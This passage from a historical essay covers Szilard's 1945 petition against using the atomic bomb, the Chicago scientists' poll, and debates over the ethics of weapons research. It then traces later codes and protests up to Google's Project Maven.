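Lists in the National Archives contain 70 signatures for the second version. Other accounts give anywhere from 60 to 155, partly because the names were spread over nine copies, and Szilard himself usually said 67. Ten of the signers were women, and many worked in biology or health. The best-known physicist apart from Szilard was Eugene Wigner. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed; Franck did not.

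Compton later claimed that Szilard had at first demanded outright rejection of the bomb and that his colleagues had forced him to accept its use after a warning to Japan. Kirstein replies that the two versions of the petition were strikingly similar and that neither opposed the bomb unconditionally. Szilard did leave room for its use in both, but the earlier version ended by asking Truman not to use the bomb in the present phase of the war, with no exceptions, while the later one ended with conditions under which he could. A scientist who thought Japan should have one more chance to surrender could sign the later version more comfortably.

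The conditions were also quite easy to meet. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, the Allies set out surrender terms, promised that Japanese soldiers could return home to peaceful lives, and threatened "prompt and utter destruction". Japan did not accept. Truman could therefore have claimed that he had met most of the petition's conditions, even without reading it. Szilard could have answered that the terms were not detailed, since they did not settle the emperor's future, and that the Allies had not mentioned an atomic bomb. But he had not asked for a warning about the bomb or a demonstration in either version of the petition, although writers often say that he did. In 1960 he said that forcing an end to the war by threatening violence was in a sense as immoral as using violence, and that the United States should have negotiated.

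The signers disagreed about when to reveal the bomb. Szilard told Compton on 19 July that some favoured revealing it early, because other countries would distrust the United States if it seemed to be hiding the weapon. Others wanted to wait until the government had decided on its postwar policy.

### Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and those who refused to sign

Wigner took the petition to the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge. Eighteen scientists there supported most of it in a petition of 13 July but replaced the last paragraph. They wanted America's allies to share responsibility for the decision and asked for "convincing warnings" that Japan would face a new weapon if it did not surrender.

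At least sixty-seven people at Oak Ridge signed another text, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction". One of them was Howard Gest, a young bacteriologist who worked as a nuclear chemist during the war. Decades later he went through the files in the National Archives, and in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* he counts about 150 signers at the two sites. That was far more than the four men who backed the Manifesto to the Europeans in 1914. The signers were still a small share of the project's staff, but most employees did not know what they were making, and the army stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at Oak Ridge.

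Szilard's petition never circulated at Los Alamos. Edward Teller later said that he had wanted to collect signatures there, but that Oppenheimer persuaded him scientists had no business applying political pressure. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes an interview in which Teller said he was ashamed of having given in. His regret is hard to reconcile with his July 1945 letter to Szilard, in which he argued that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal.

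George Parker, a chemist at Oak Ridge, gave the most detailed reasons for opposing the petition. He and a colleague, D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition in which they claimed to speak for people with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific. They thought people always feared new weapons and then got used to them, and that atomic bombs would also become an "everyday implement of war". They accused Szilard of endangering the project's security. In a separate letter to Compton, Parker added that using the bomb would help American diplomacy "tame the present hard-booted Russian ego".

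The strongest argument from supporters of immediate use was that asking Truman to wait meant asking him to accept more soldiers' deaths with each extra week of war. Szilard did not discuss this in either version of his petition. Their prediction about people getting used to the bomb has been wrong so far, since no government has used one in war since 1945. Parker's remark about the Soviet Union shows that some supporters were thinking about more than the war with Japan, as Szilard had suspected since his talk with Byrnes.

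### How the petition missed Truman

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. To keep the signers' names from the army, he gave Compton the signed copy in a sealed envelope on 19 July and asked that only someone authorised to open the president's mail read it.

Compton passed the petition to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, on 24 July. Nichols forwarded it to Groves on 25 July, along with the papers from Oak Ridge, and recommended sending everything to the president with suitable comments. He thought this would help keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels, and he claimed that the papers, taken together, generally supported the existing plans. The army issued the order to drop the bomb the same day.

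Groves kept the papers for about a week. They reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Germany, and an assistant put them in a secret file. R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained in 1946 that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel. He said that sending the petition on would therefore have served "no useful purpose". Arneson's memorandum shows that the documents did not go to the White House, although Compton and a colleague later wrote that they had.

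Even without Groves's delay, the petition from seventy scientists would probably not have changed the outcome. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, had a much better chance of influencing Truman than Szilard did. On 27 June he proposed giving Japan two or three days' warning of the bomb and assurances about the emperor. He then resigned and saw Truman in person to argue that the naval blockade made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the question carefully, and the plans went ahead.

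Szilard later mocked his decision to send the petition through Groves. In his story *My Trial as a War Criminal*, the Soviet Union occupies New York and tries him for the bombing of Hiroshima. He offers the petition in his defence, but the prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to send it that way.

The army kept the petition secret until 1958. When Szilard tried to publish it in August 1945, an officer told him that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Officials also drew up lists classifying the signers as "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who archived these documents, concludes in his notes to the 17 July petition that the lists were meant for retaliation. Kirstein finds no evidence of a purge. The Nuclear Museum writes that few of the signers continued in weapons research, because many could not get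 a security clearance and others did not want to. Groves certainly looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, but found none.

### What the Chicago scientists voted for

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a chemist who helped to run the laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Section chiefs showed people five options, and each person put the number of the closest one in an envelope. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945), Daniels reported 150 votes:

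| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would be militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
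| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The percentages are correct, but the date in the online transcription, Thursday 18 July, is wrong because 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Historians usually give 12 July, which was a Thursday, and JF Ptak Science Books (2008) also places the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July.

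About 250 scientists were eligible, so some 60 per cent voted, though Daniels put the share at about two-thirds. Even if all of the hundred or so who did not vote had preferred option 1, it would still have fallen just short of a majority. The poll is therefore good evidence that most scientists at the laboratory did not put immediate, unrestricted use first. However, it left out the laboratory's Argonne site and patent staff, and it covered only Chicago, so it cannot show what scientists at Los Alamos or Oak Ridge wanted.

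Option 2, which won the most votes, is the hardest to interpret. Kirstein notes that people used "military demonstration" both for a limited attack on a military target with few civilians nearby and as a euphemism for bombing a city. The promise of a further chance to surrender before "full use" suggests something well short of destroying a city. But a supporter of Truman's decision could argue that Hiroshima, which had an army headquarters, was the military demonstration, and that the United States then called on Japan to surrender before it bombed Nagasaki three days later. The voters in Daniels's poll had only one sentence describing the option, and they may not all have read it the same way.

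This ambiguity let both sides count the 69 votes for option 2 in their favour. Nichols added them to the votes for option 1 and wrote that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added them to the votes for option 3 and found that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration and a new chance to surrender first.

A third claim is wrong. Mitchell (2025), in *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*, writes that over 80 per cent favoured "a demonstration shot only". He seems to have added options 2, 3 and 4, which come to 83 per cent. But options 2 and 3 allowed full use if Japan still refused to surrender, and option 2 may have included an attack on people. Only the 11 per cent who chose option 4 wanted a demonstration and nothing more. They and the three people who chose secrecy made up the 13 per cent who opposed any military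 use in the war. The other 87 per cent accepted it in some form, most of them only after Japan had been given another chance.

Compton also offered no option for publishing surrender terms first, which was the main condition in Szilard's final petition, or for an explicit warning, which the eighteen at Oak Ridge wanted. Some who voted for option 2 may have preferred one of these.

### The scientists' movement after Hiroshima

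The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Atlantic puts the immediate and later deaths at between 150,000 and 220,000. Scientists could now argue in public because the bomb was no longer secret. On 2 September newspapers reported that seventeen scientists in Chicago were horrified by how the government had used their discovery. Their spokesman, Samuel Allison, had helped direct the first test. According to the news report *Scientists Horrified*, he said he had hoped America could end the war by dropping a bomb on an unoccupied island or in Japanese waters.

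Scientists at the project's main sites formed associations that autumn, which soon united in a national federation. About ninety per cent of the Metallurgical Laboratory's scientists joined the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, far more than had signed the petition. Joining was easier once the war was over and the army could no longer accuse members of giving away the secret of the bomb. The aims were also less divisive, because a scientist who approved of Hiroshima could still want civilian control and an agreement with the Soviet Union.

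In December 1945 Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago to inform the public about nuclear weapons. It published the censored Franck Report in May 1946. Rabinowitch had asked the army to release the report as part of a campaign over who should control atomic energy. The War Department supported a bill that would have given military officers a large role. The scientists lobbied for a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, and gave lectures, wrote articles and testified in Congress.

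The scientists largely won their campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and a civilian commission took over from the Manhattan Project the following January. Truman and many in Congress also preferred civilian control, but without the scientists' campaign the War Department's bill might well have passed before anyone organised against it. The new commission went on making bombs, however, and the Act imposed severe penalties for revealing nuclear secrets, even though freedom from wartime secrecy had been one of the scientists' main aims.

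The scientists failed to get international control, which Franck's committee had considered far more important. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and would not accept inspections or the loss of its veto. In October 1947 Szilard wrote that the two countries were deadlocked and that events might be out of both governments' control within six months.

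Franck's committee had predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. The later failure to reach one does not prove the committee right. Yoshida and von Hippel doubt that a demonstration and an offer of international control would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia. They also suggest that the horror of Hiroshima may have created a stronger taboo against nuclear weapons than a harmless explosion could have. The committee had assumed that the Soviet government would first learn of the bomb when the United States revealed it, but Stalin had known about the project for years from his spies, and knew that his allies had kept it from him.

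## What the cases share, where they differ, and the reasons scientists gave

In 1939 Leo Szilard asked the American government to look into an atomic bomb, and in 1945 he petitioned against using it. Many other scientists of the period proposed weapons to their governments, but very few later tried to restrain those weapons.

### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who proposed it | How scientists joined | Stated purpose | Dissent | Outcome |
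|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German gas, 1914–1918 | An army officer suggested chemicals; Haber proposed chlorine | Haber's own staff, volunteers and men already in uniform | Break the deadlock in the trenches | Born declined; Staudinger objected in print in 1919 | Germany used gas from 1915 without decisive effect |
| British and French gas, 1915–1918 | Governments and generals, after Ypres | Committees of officers and scientists | Retaliation and protection | No organised dissent known; Richardson later destroyed his papers | Both countries used gas |
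| American gas, 1917–1918 | The Bureau of Mines, a civilian agency | Chemists volunteered, many through their universities | Protect American troops | No organised dissent known | Mass production, then a campaign by chemists to keep the programme |
| German nerve agents, 1936–1945 | An industrial chemist found tabun by accident, and his firm told the army | Company staff, army laboratories, research institutes | Insecticides, then weapons | None known | Large stocks that Germany never used in battle |
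| Japanese biological weapons, 1932–1945 | Ishii, an army doctor | Professors sent students and junior colleagues | Officially, preventing epidemics | Kawamura and Yokoyama refused | Deadly experiments on prisoners and attacks on Chinese civilians |
| British and American biological weapons, 1940–1945 | Officials and their scientific advisers | Governments invited leading bacteriologists | Readiness to retaliate | None organised; Rosebury warned the public in 1949 | Neither country used them |
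| German uranium project, 1939–1945 | Harteck and Groth wrote to the army | The army drafted physicists | Energy and possibly an explosive | Houtermans sent the Americans a warning in 1941 | No bomb and no working reactor |
| Allied atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | Szilard in the United States; Frisch and Peierls in Britain | Contracts with universities, personal invitations | Forestall a German bomb | Rotblat left in 1944; Franck Report and petitions in June and July 1945 | The United States destroyed two cities |

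Scientists or technical officials made the decisive proposal in at least five of these eight programmes. The clearest exceptions are Britain and France in 1915, where governments and generals wanted gas because Germany had used it, and then looked for chemists.

Protective work often led to offensive work. The best example is the American gas programme, which began with masks and was making new poisons within about a year. Ishii's teams filtered water for troops and worked on germ warfare under the same official name. Haber's institute, by contrast, worked on irritants before the army asked for protection, and the atomic programmes had no protective stage.

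Organised dissent came late, and the only large example is the Chicago protest of June and July 1945, when the bomb was almost finished. Nicolai's appeal of October 1914 was early, but it was not about weapons. Individuals often refused much sooner, as Born, Kawamura and Meitner did, because a person can turn down an invitation without knowing what anyone else thinks. Organising a group meant finding others who agreed, which wartime secrecy made very difficult. None of these refusals or protests stopped a programme.

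These patterns come from the cases that historians have studied most. Schummer notes that historical research on gas warfare in Austria, Italy and Russia is still poor. Austria-Hungary released phosgene from cylinders from June 1916, and Fritz Pregl, a leading figure in its gas programme, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1923. If officers in those countries started the work and ordered chemists to join, then scientists were the instigators less often than the well-studied cases suggest.

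The table also includes only research that became a weapons programme, so we can't use it to estimate how often armies listened to scientists or how often protective or medical work leads to weapons. Generals must have rejected many proposals that left little trace. Marie Curie spent the First World War setting up X-ray services for French surgeons, with 20 mobile units and 200 stations near the front by Webb's count. Her work is not in the table because it was never turned to offensive use.

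### Schummer's case against weapons research

Many of the reasons scientists gave for their work date from after the war in question. The historian Daniel Kevles, in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Scientists and War*, found no moral anguish among the American gas chemists of 1917 and 1918, so these chemists may have seen no need to justify their work at the time. Schummer considers thirteen such reasons and rejects them all. He argues that creating a new weapon is wrong under both main kinds of ethical theory.

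Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone. Schummer argues that knowledge of a powerful weapon always leaks, through spies or analysis of tests, and eventually reaches enemies and terrorists. Every later use by anyone is therefore a consequence of the original research. Other scientists will also build on that research to develop something worse, and the inventor shares responsibility for that. Schummer thinks this harm must outweigh whatever good the weapon does in one particular war.

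Nerve agents fit his argument well. Germany never used tabun in battle, but the Soviet and American armies discovered the German work in 1945 and began a new arms race. Iraq then used tabun in its war with Iran in the 1980s. The staff at IG Farben could have predicted that someone would eventually use such a poison on people, even if they could not have predicted that particular war.

In duty-based theories, some acts are wrong even when they turn out well. Schummer applies Immanuel Kant's test, which is to act only on rules that you could reasonably want everyone to follow. The rule a chemist must consider is "chemical weapons research is generally permitted". Anyone who would deny that permission to irresponsible people has already rejected the rule. He adds that you need not be a pacifist to agree, because you can accept the use of existing weapons in some wars and still oppose creating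 new ones.

The utilitarian half of Schummer's case has a serious gap. The consequences of an act are the difference between what happens if someone does it and what would have happened otherwise. Schummer counts all the harm that follows a weapon's invention but says very little about what would have happened if the scientist had refused. Suppose other chemists would have found nerve agents five years later. IG Farben would then be responsible for the difference those five years made, including who got the weapon first, but not for every death from nerve agents since.

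This is a realistic possibility. Schummer himself reports that British chemists at the company ICI found another family of nerve agents in 1952, apparently also while looking for pesticides. The Allies had captured the German research by then, so the chemists had earlier work to build on. Still, their discovery suggests that insecticide research would have led someone to these compounds before long.

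Schummer answers this sort of reasoning with an example of theft. A man lies unconscious in the street with money in his hand, and you take it, thinking that somebody else will if you don't. No court would accept that excuse. I think Schummer is right about guilt, but guilt belongs to the duty-based half of his argument. A strict utilitarian cares only about outcomes, so it would matter whether somebody else would have taken the money anyway.

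The duty-based half avoids this problem, but it depends on how the rule is worded. Frisch and Peierls could have proposed a narrower rule that allows research on a terrible weapon only if an enemy who would use it is probably already building it. It is much easier to want everyone to follow that rule, but two frightened countries could both follow it in good faith and end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

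### Just-war arguments and other positions

The main alternative comes from just-war theory, a long tradition of thought about when and how countries may fight. It requires a just cause, and requires armies to spare civilians and avoid harm out of proportion to their aims. Fichtelberg (2006) applies these rules to engineers. He accepts that designing weapons is necessary for national defence and so can be permissible. Designers have what he calls "second order responsibility", rather like that of an accessory to a crime, and must answer for who they work for and what they design. But an engineer who designs an ordinary weapon is not to blame if an army turns it on civilians.

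Schummer would reject that last claim. He thinks just-war theory is irrelevant because it judges a particular war, while a weapon remains available to every side in all later wars. His argument is strongest for new kinds of weapon and weaker for a small improvement to an ordinary gun, which gives later users little they did not already have.

Just-war standards are not especially lenient towards the scientists in this history. Ishii's programme met none of them. Haber's use of chlorine broke the Hague ban on poison, in a war in which Germany had invaded neutral Belgium. The Manhattan Project is the difficult case. Stopping Hitler was as just a cause as any, but Contakes and Jashinsky (2016), in *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work*, point out that people generally regard nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, and Frisch and Peierls had said much the same in 1940. One could defend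 building the bomb purely as a deterrent, but the scientists would then have needed some guarantee about its use, and none of them got one.

The chemist Jeffrey Kovac discusses just-war theory at length but reaches a conclusion close to Schummer's. In *Science, Ethics and War* (2013), he writes as a pacifist and argues that modern total war inevitably kills innocent people. He concludes that most, if not all, war-related research is at least morally suspect and "probably" prohibited. In a 2016 article on chemical weapons, Kovac writes that chemists have obligations to their country and their profession as well as to humanity, and these can conflict. Schummer sees no real conflict here because he gives patriotism no moral weight.

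The philosopher John Forge's position has become stricter. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he argued that no weapon is inherently defensive and that engineers have a duty, though not an absolute one, not to provide the means to harm. According to a review by Leveringhaus, he later held that designing weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. The publisher's summary of Forge's later book gives his premise as "harming without justification is always wrong". But self-defence can justify harm, so to condemn all weapons design he must also claim that a designer can never know enough about how people will use the weapon. That claim is the part of his argument closest to Schummer's.

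Paldy (2015), in *A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers*, proposes the narrower rule that scientists should stay out of research and development that violates international law or arms control agreements. This rule is far easier to apply than either theory, but it would have stopped very little between 1915 and 1945 because the Hague and Geneva agreements restricted the use of weapons but not research on them.

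### Duty to one's country

Haber's maxim about working for mankind in peace and the fatherland in war is the best-known statement of this reason, but not the best argument for it. According to Contakes and Jashinsky, Harold Urey, a chemist who worked on separating uranium for the Manhattan Project, held that scientists are responsible first to their governments. This has some force in a democracy, because voters choose a government to decide how to defend them, and a physicist who refuses weapons work puts a private judgment in place of theirs.

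The same article quotes a more careful version from 1967, when students were protesting against Dow Chemical for making napalm. Dow's president, Ted Doan, said the company had made its own moral judgment of the government's long-range goals and supported them. He said it would stop if "despotic leaders" took the country away from its historic purposes. Doan, unlike Haber, accepted that the duty has conditions and that somebody has to check whether they are met.

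A rule that scientists may help defend their own country against attack meets Schummer's objection that morality must be impartial between countries, because the rule applies to scientists in every country. Most people accept a similar rule for parents, that they should all look after their own children first. But the rule for scientists also permits the enemy's scientists to help when their country is the one under attack, so a scientist still has to ask which side is in the right. The ninety-three Germans who signed the manifesto of October 1914 pledged their honour on their answer to that question without checking the facts.

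A duty to help one's country does not require work on any particular weapon. Born built aircraft radios and Curie ran X-ray units, and nobody could reasonably say that either had deserted their country.

### "I only did the research"

Louis Fieser asked why the investigator should have to judge how others used napalm. The strongest version of his argument is that an inventor cannot control what generals do and often cannot foresee it. This was also a respectable opinion at the time. A September 1939 article in *Time*, cited by Webb, absolved scientists of blame for what "men of bad will" did with their discoveries.

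Contakes and Jashinsky test Fieser's excuse with a scale of seven imaginary projects. At one end is an incendiary for burning the carcasses of diseased livestock. Further along are weapons for general military use, then bombs for factory workers' housing, then weapons for burning whole cities. At the far end is a bomb designed for schools and playgrounds, which nobody in the war deliberately made. They conclude that Fieser began near the middle of the scale, when attacks on cities were possible but seemed unlikely. In their view, he moved towards weapons for burning cities as the war went on, so his question about the investigator's role made more sense in 1941 than in 1944.

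They do not hold him responsible for everything, as Schummer would. They doubt that he could have foreseen how armies would use napalm after the war, and think his wartime work might be justifiable in principle to someone who accepts the arguments for bombing cities. Foreseeability seems to me the better standard, if people keep applying it as a project changes. Hahn could not have foreseen Hiroshima while studying uranium in 1938. Haber knew exactly what he was making, and as an officer, adviser and ministry official he also helped decide where it went.

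### Preventing greater harm

Defenders of gas, including Haber, said it was humane or would shorten the war. Frisch and Peierls argued for building an atomic bomb to deter Germany from using one, which is a better argument.

Schummer replies that deterrence depends on a balance between two sides, and that research into new weapons upsets the balance. This may be a fair objection to much Cold War research. It does not work against Frisch and Peierls, who feared that only Germany would have the bomb. In that situation, Allied research would have created a balance.

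But their reasoning held only while Germany was a threat, which was doubtful by late 1944 and no longer true by May 1945. Saving lives in the war against Japan may have been a good reason to continue, but it was a reason to use the bomb, and many of the scientists had joined to prevent its use. Hardly anyone except Rotblat reconsidered whether to keep working on it.

### How long a technical lead lasted

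Haber told Ludendorff in 1917 that mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win before the Allies had it too. His test can be applied to three weapons by comparing the lead with the time left in the war:

| Weapon | First use | The other side's answer | Lead | War left after first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | April 1915 | British attack, September 1915 | 5 months | 43 months |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | French use, June 1918 | 11 months | 16 months |
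| Atomic bomb | August 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years | 9 days |

Germany's lead in chlorine lasted for about an eighth of the time left in the war, and its lead in mustard gas lasted for more than two-thirds, but Germany still lost. Only the atomic bomb passes Haber's test, and it ended a war that the United States was already winning.

The figures are not quite comparable, because the Soviet Union tested its bomb but did not use it. They also measure the time taken to copy the weapon, and protection could come much sooner. The delay in copying was mostly industrial, since Allied chemists rarely had trouble identifying a new gas.

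Tabun gave Germany a much longer lead, more than eight years, because Germany kept the discovery secret and never used the weapon. Firing tabun shells would have given Germany's enemies a sample.

### Being in a race

Szilard, Rotblat and many others worked on the bomb because they thought Germany might build it first. Schummer answers that the pressure of an arms race does not relieve anyone of moral responsibility. This is true, but I doubt it would have troubled Szilard, who never denied his responsibility and thought building the bomb was the less dangerous choice.

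The lead times are a better way to judge the argument, because they show how much harm coming second could have done. Britain and France were twice months behind in gas and survived, helped by masks and ordinary artillery. Being even a few months behind Hitler in getting an atomic bomb could have been fatal, since there was no defence against it and Germany could have destroyed Allied cities without fear of retaliation. The race was therefore a strong reason for the Allied physicists in 1940, when they knew that Germany was working on uranium but could not tell how far it had got. Some writers nevertheless think the race was a mistake.

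Fear of falling behind the enemy was a much weaker reason for making new poison gases. Haber could hardly use it, because he started the contest in lethal gas. The French tear-gas grenades he blamed had not put Germany in danger of falling behind.

People are also tempted to exploit a lead that will run out. Webb writes that Bertrand Russell, whom Britain imprisoned in 1918 for opposing the war, favoured a preventive nuclear strike while only the United States had the bomb. Once the Soviet Union had one too, he opposed all nuclear weapons. Historians dispute whether Russell wanted an actual attack or only the threat of one. Either way, the American lead made him willing to consider the idea, even though he was far less warlike than most of the people in charge of the bomb.

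### Replaceability

Bruno Tesch, who ran a firm that supplied Zyklon B to the death camps, also gave this excuse. According to Contakes and Jashinsky, he argued after the war that the killings would have gone ahead by other means if he had refused. The tribunal sentenced him to death. His case supports Schummer's view that the excuse does not reduce guilt, even when the facts behind it are true.

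A junior physicist at Los Alamos is a more sympathetic example. The project carried on without Rotblat, and such a physicist could accurately say "they will manage without me." But this also undermines the appeal to patriotism, because if the project will manage just as well without you, refusing does your country no harm, and you can hardly claim that duty requires you to stay.

The excuse that someone else would have done the work is much less accurate for the people who started programmes. Haber would have been hard to replace, if Szöllösi-Janze is right about him, and Szilard and Ishii each spent years pressing an idea that had few other advocates.

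Other countries could soon make the same weapons, but they knew that the weapons worked and often had an example to study or, in the Soviet case, spies inside the project. A country starting without that knowledge would usually have taken longer. The short leads are therefore closer to a minimum for how long the world might have waited if the first group had refused, which makes them weaker evidence for replaceability than they might seem.

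Even a short delay in developing a weapon can matter a great deal. If the Manhattan Project had run a year late, the war with Japan would almost certainly have ended without atomic bombs, though perhaps after an invasion or a longer blockade that also killed many people. Someone would probably have built the bomb eventually, but that is very little evidence about whether anyone would have dropped it on Hiroshima.

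### Keeping influence by staying inside

James Franck had the best version of this argument, because he had joined on the condition that he be heard on the bomb's use. Only an insider could have written the Franck Report, since outsiders would not have known about the bomb.

Neither the report nor Szilard's petition changed the decision, and neither did Ralph Bard, even though he saw Truman in person. Haber's warning about mustard gas had also failed. Otto Ambros may have been the most successful insider, if he really did help talk Hitler out of using tabun, but he was telling Hitler that using it would be bad for Germany. Insiders seem to have been heard mainly when their advice suited the aims of the people they were advising.

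Staying did help some scientists later. The campaign for civilian control of atomic energy succeeded partly because its leaders had built the bomb and could speak about it with authority. But they would have had most of that authority even if they had left when Germany surrendered. Rotblat left before then, and in 1955 he was one of the eleven signatories of Russell and Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war. The manifesto led to an international conference of scientists at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years later. Leaving Los Alamos early does not seem to have reduced Rotblat's influence over nuclear weapons.

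## What researchers today have taken from this history

The scientists who met at Pugwash from 1957 were concerned mainly with nuclear weapons, but some also wanted a stronger treaty on gas. Matthew Meselson, who had pointed out how much the Geneva Protocol left open, spent decades arguing for a ban on possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. A treaty banning both opened for signature in January 1993.

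### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. All but a few countries have joined. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline.

The drafters defined a chemical weapon by its purpose, which avoided the old arguments about cylinders and the "sole object" of a shell. Any poison counts as a chemical weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted use and in a quantity that fits that use. A factory may make phosgene for plastics but not for shells. The ban also covers poisons that nobody has discovered yet, but it omits napalm, which Schummer considers a serious gap.

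Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit declared plants. A government can also demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member country, though none did so in the convention's first twenty-five years. The inspectors depend heavily on what governments tell them. Syria reported in August 2014 that it had destroyed its weapons, but investigators later confirmed many more chemical attacks there.

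The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection. Schummer calculates that a tonne of the most poisonous one could in theory kill almost a billion people, and he treats the exemption as permission for weapons research. This overstates the legal position, since the treaty bans developing chemical weapons, and testing masks and antidotes requires some poison. His figure of eighty countries with weapons research units is also too high. It comes from governments' 2015 declarations to the OPCW, which also cover ordinary chemical plants. Only 23 of those declarations concerned the most dangerous class. His underlying worry is sound, though, because inspectors can measure a stock of poison without being able to establish what a chemist intends to do with the results of the research.

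The negotiators also needed scientists who were willing to disclose secret weapons work. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at a Moscow weapons institute, revealed in a newspaper that his country had developed new nerve agents while negotiating to ban them. The authorities arrested him, then dropped the case in 1994. Governments did not add these agents to the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals until 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

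### Codes for chemists and reviews for biologists

In 2015 a group of more than thirty chemists from over twenty countries wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the OPCW's support. The group wanted chemists to learn how people have misused chemistry, to guard materials against theft, and to make sure that the people they supervise do not use them to do harm. The guidelines are voluntary, and the group meant them as a basis for professional codes. Schummer wrote in 2018 that only one such code, the German Chemical Society's, mentioned chemical weapons, and that it condemned producing them but not researching them.

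Such guidelines can help a chemist who has never thought about misuse. They would have made little difference to Haber, Conant or Kuhn, who knew what they were making and for whom. A chemist in a lawful government defence laboratory today could follow all of the guidelines.

Biologists have accepted more outside review, partly because the treaty covering their field is weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling these weapons, but its parties have never agreed on inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

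Much of the oversight of biology comes from the bodies that pay for research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. It changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Flu researchers suspended such experiments for a year, and the US government began requiring reviews of some dangerous work it funded. It has rewritten the rules several times since.

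Reviewing an experiment before it begins improves on Szilard's attempts to stop papers that were already written. But a privately funded laboratory can avoid a rule that applies only to public funding. The reviewers also look for risks of accidents and of misuse by outsiders. They are not there to stop a government that wants a weapon, and between 1915 and 1945 it was usually a government that wanted one.

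### The Science Council of Japan

Japanese scientists went further than either profession and rejected military research. In April 1950 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared that they would never take part in research for war. It made a similar declaration in 1967, after members learned that the US Army had helped pay for an international physics conference in Japan. Both declarations were about future research, and the medical profession did not discuss Unit 731 until decades later.

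The declarations were tested in 2015, when Japan's defence ministry began offering research grants to universities. In March 2017 the Council reaffirmed both statements, objecting that officials could interfere too much in the funded research. It asked universities to review each application on technical and ethical grounds, but did not rule out applying. Even so, university applications fell from 58 in 2015 to 12 in 2018, although the programme's budget had grown enormously. No professional body in the two world wars had a comparable effect on its members. The effect was limited, because companies and state institutes kept applying and universities later began applying again.

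The Council's position has since changed. In 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six scholars it had nominated and would not explain why. In 2022 its president told the government that nobody could simply separate dual-use research from other research. A law passed in June 2025 provided for the Council to change from a state body to a special corporation on 1 October 2026. The government presented this as making the Council independent, but many members feared it would become less independent, because the prime minister appoints the corporation's auditors and the people who evaluate its work. The law did not repeal the three statements, which had never been legally binding.

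### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage. Most of Google's staff learned in March 2018 that their company was helping. Several thousand signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company decided not to renew the contract. Pichai also published principles in which Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons.

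The protesters at Google won within about three months, which no group of dissenting scientists managed between 1915 and 1945. They could talk to one another on the company's network and to reporters, and they could easily find other jobs. But they stopped only Google, and other firms took over the work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Maven among the military AI systems already in use.

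Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments support national security. By then the company had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about fifty employees after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with Israel.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

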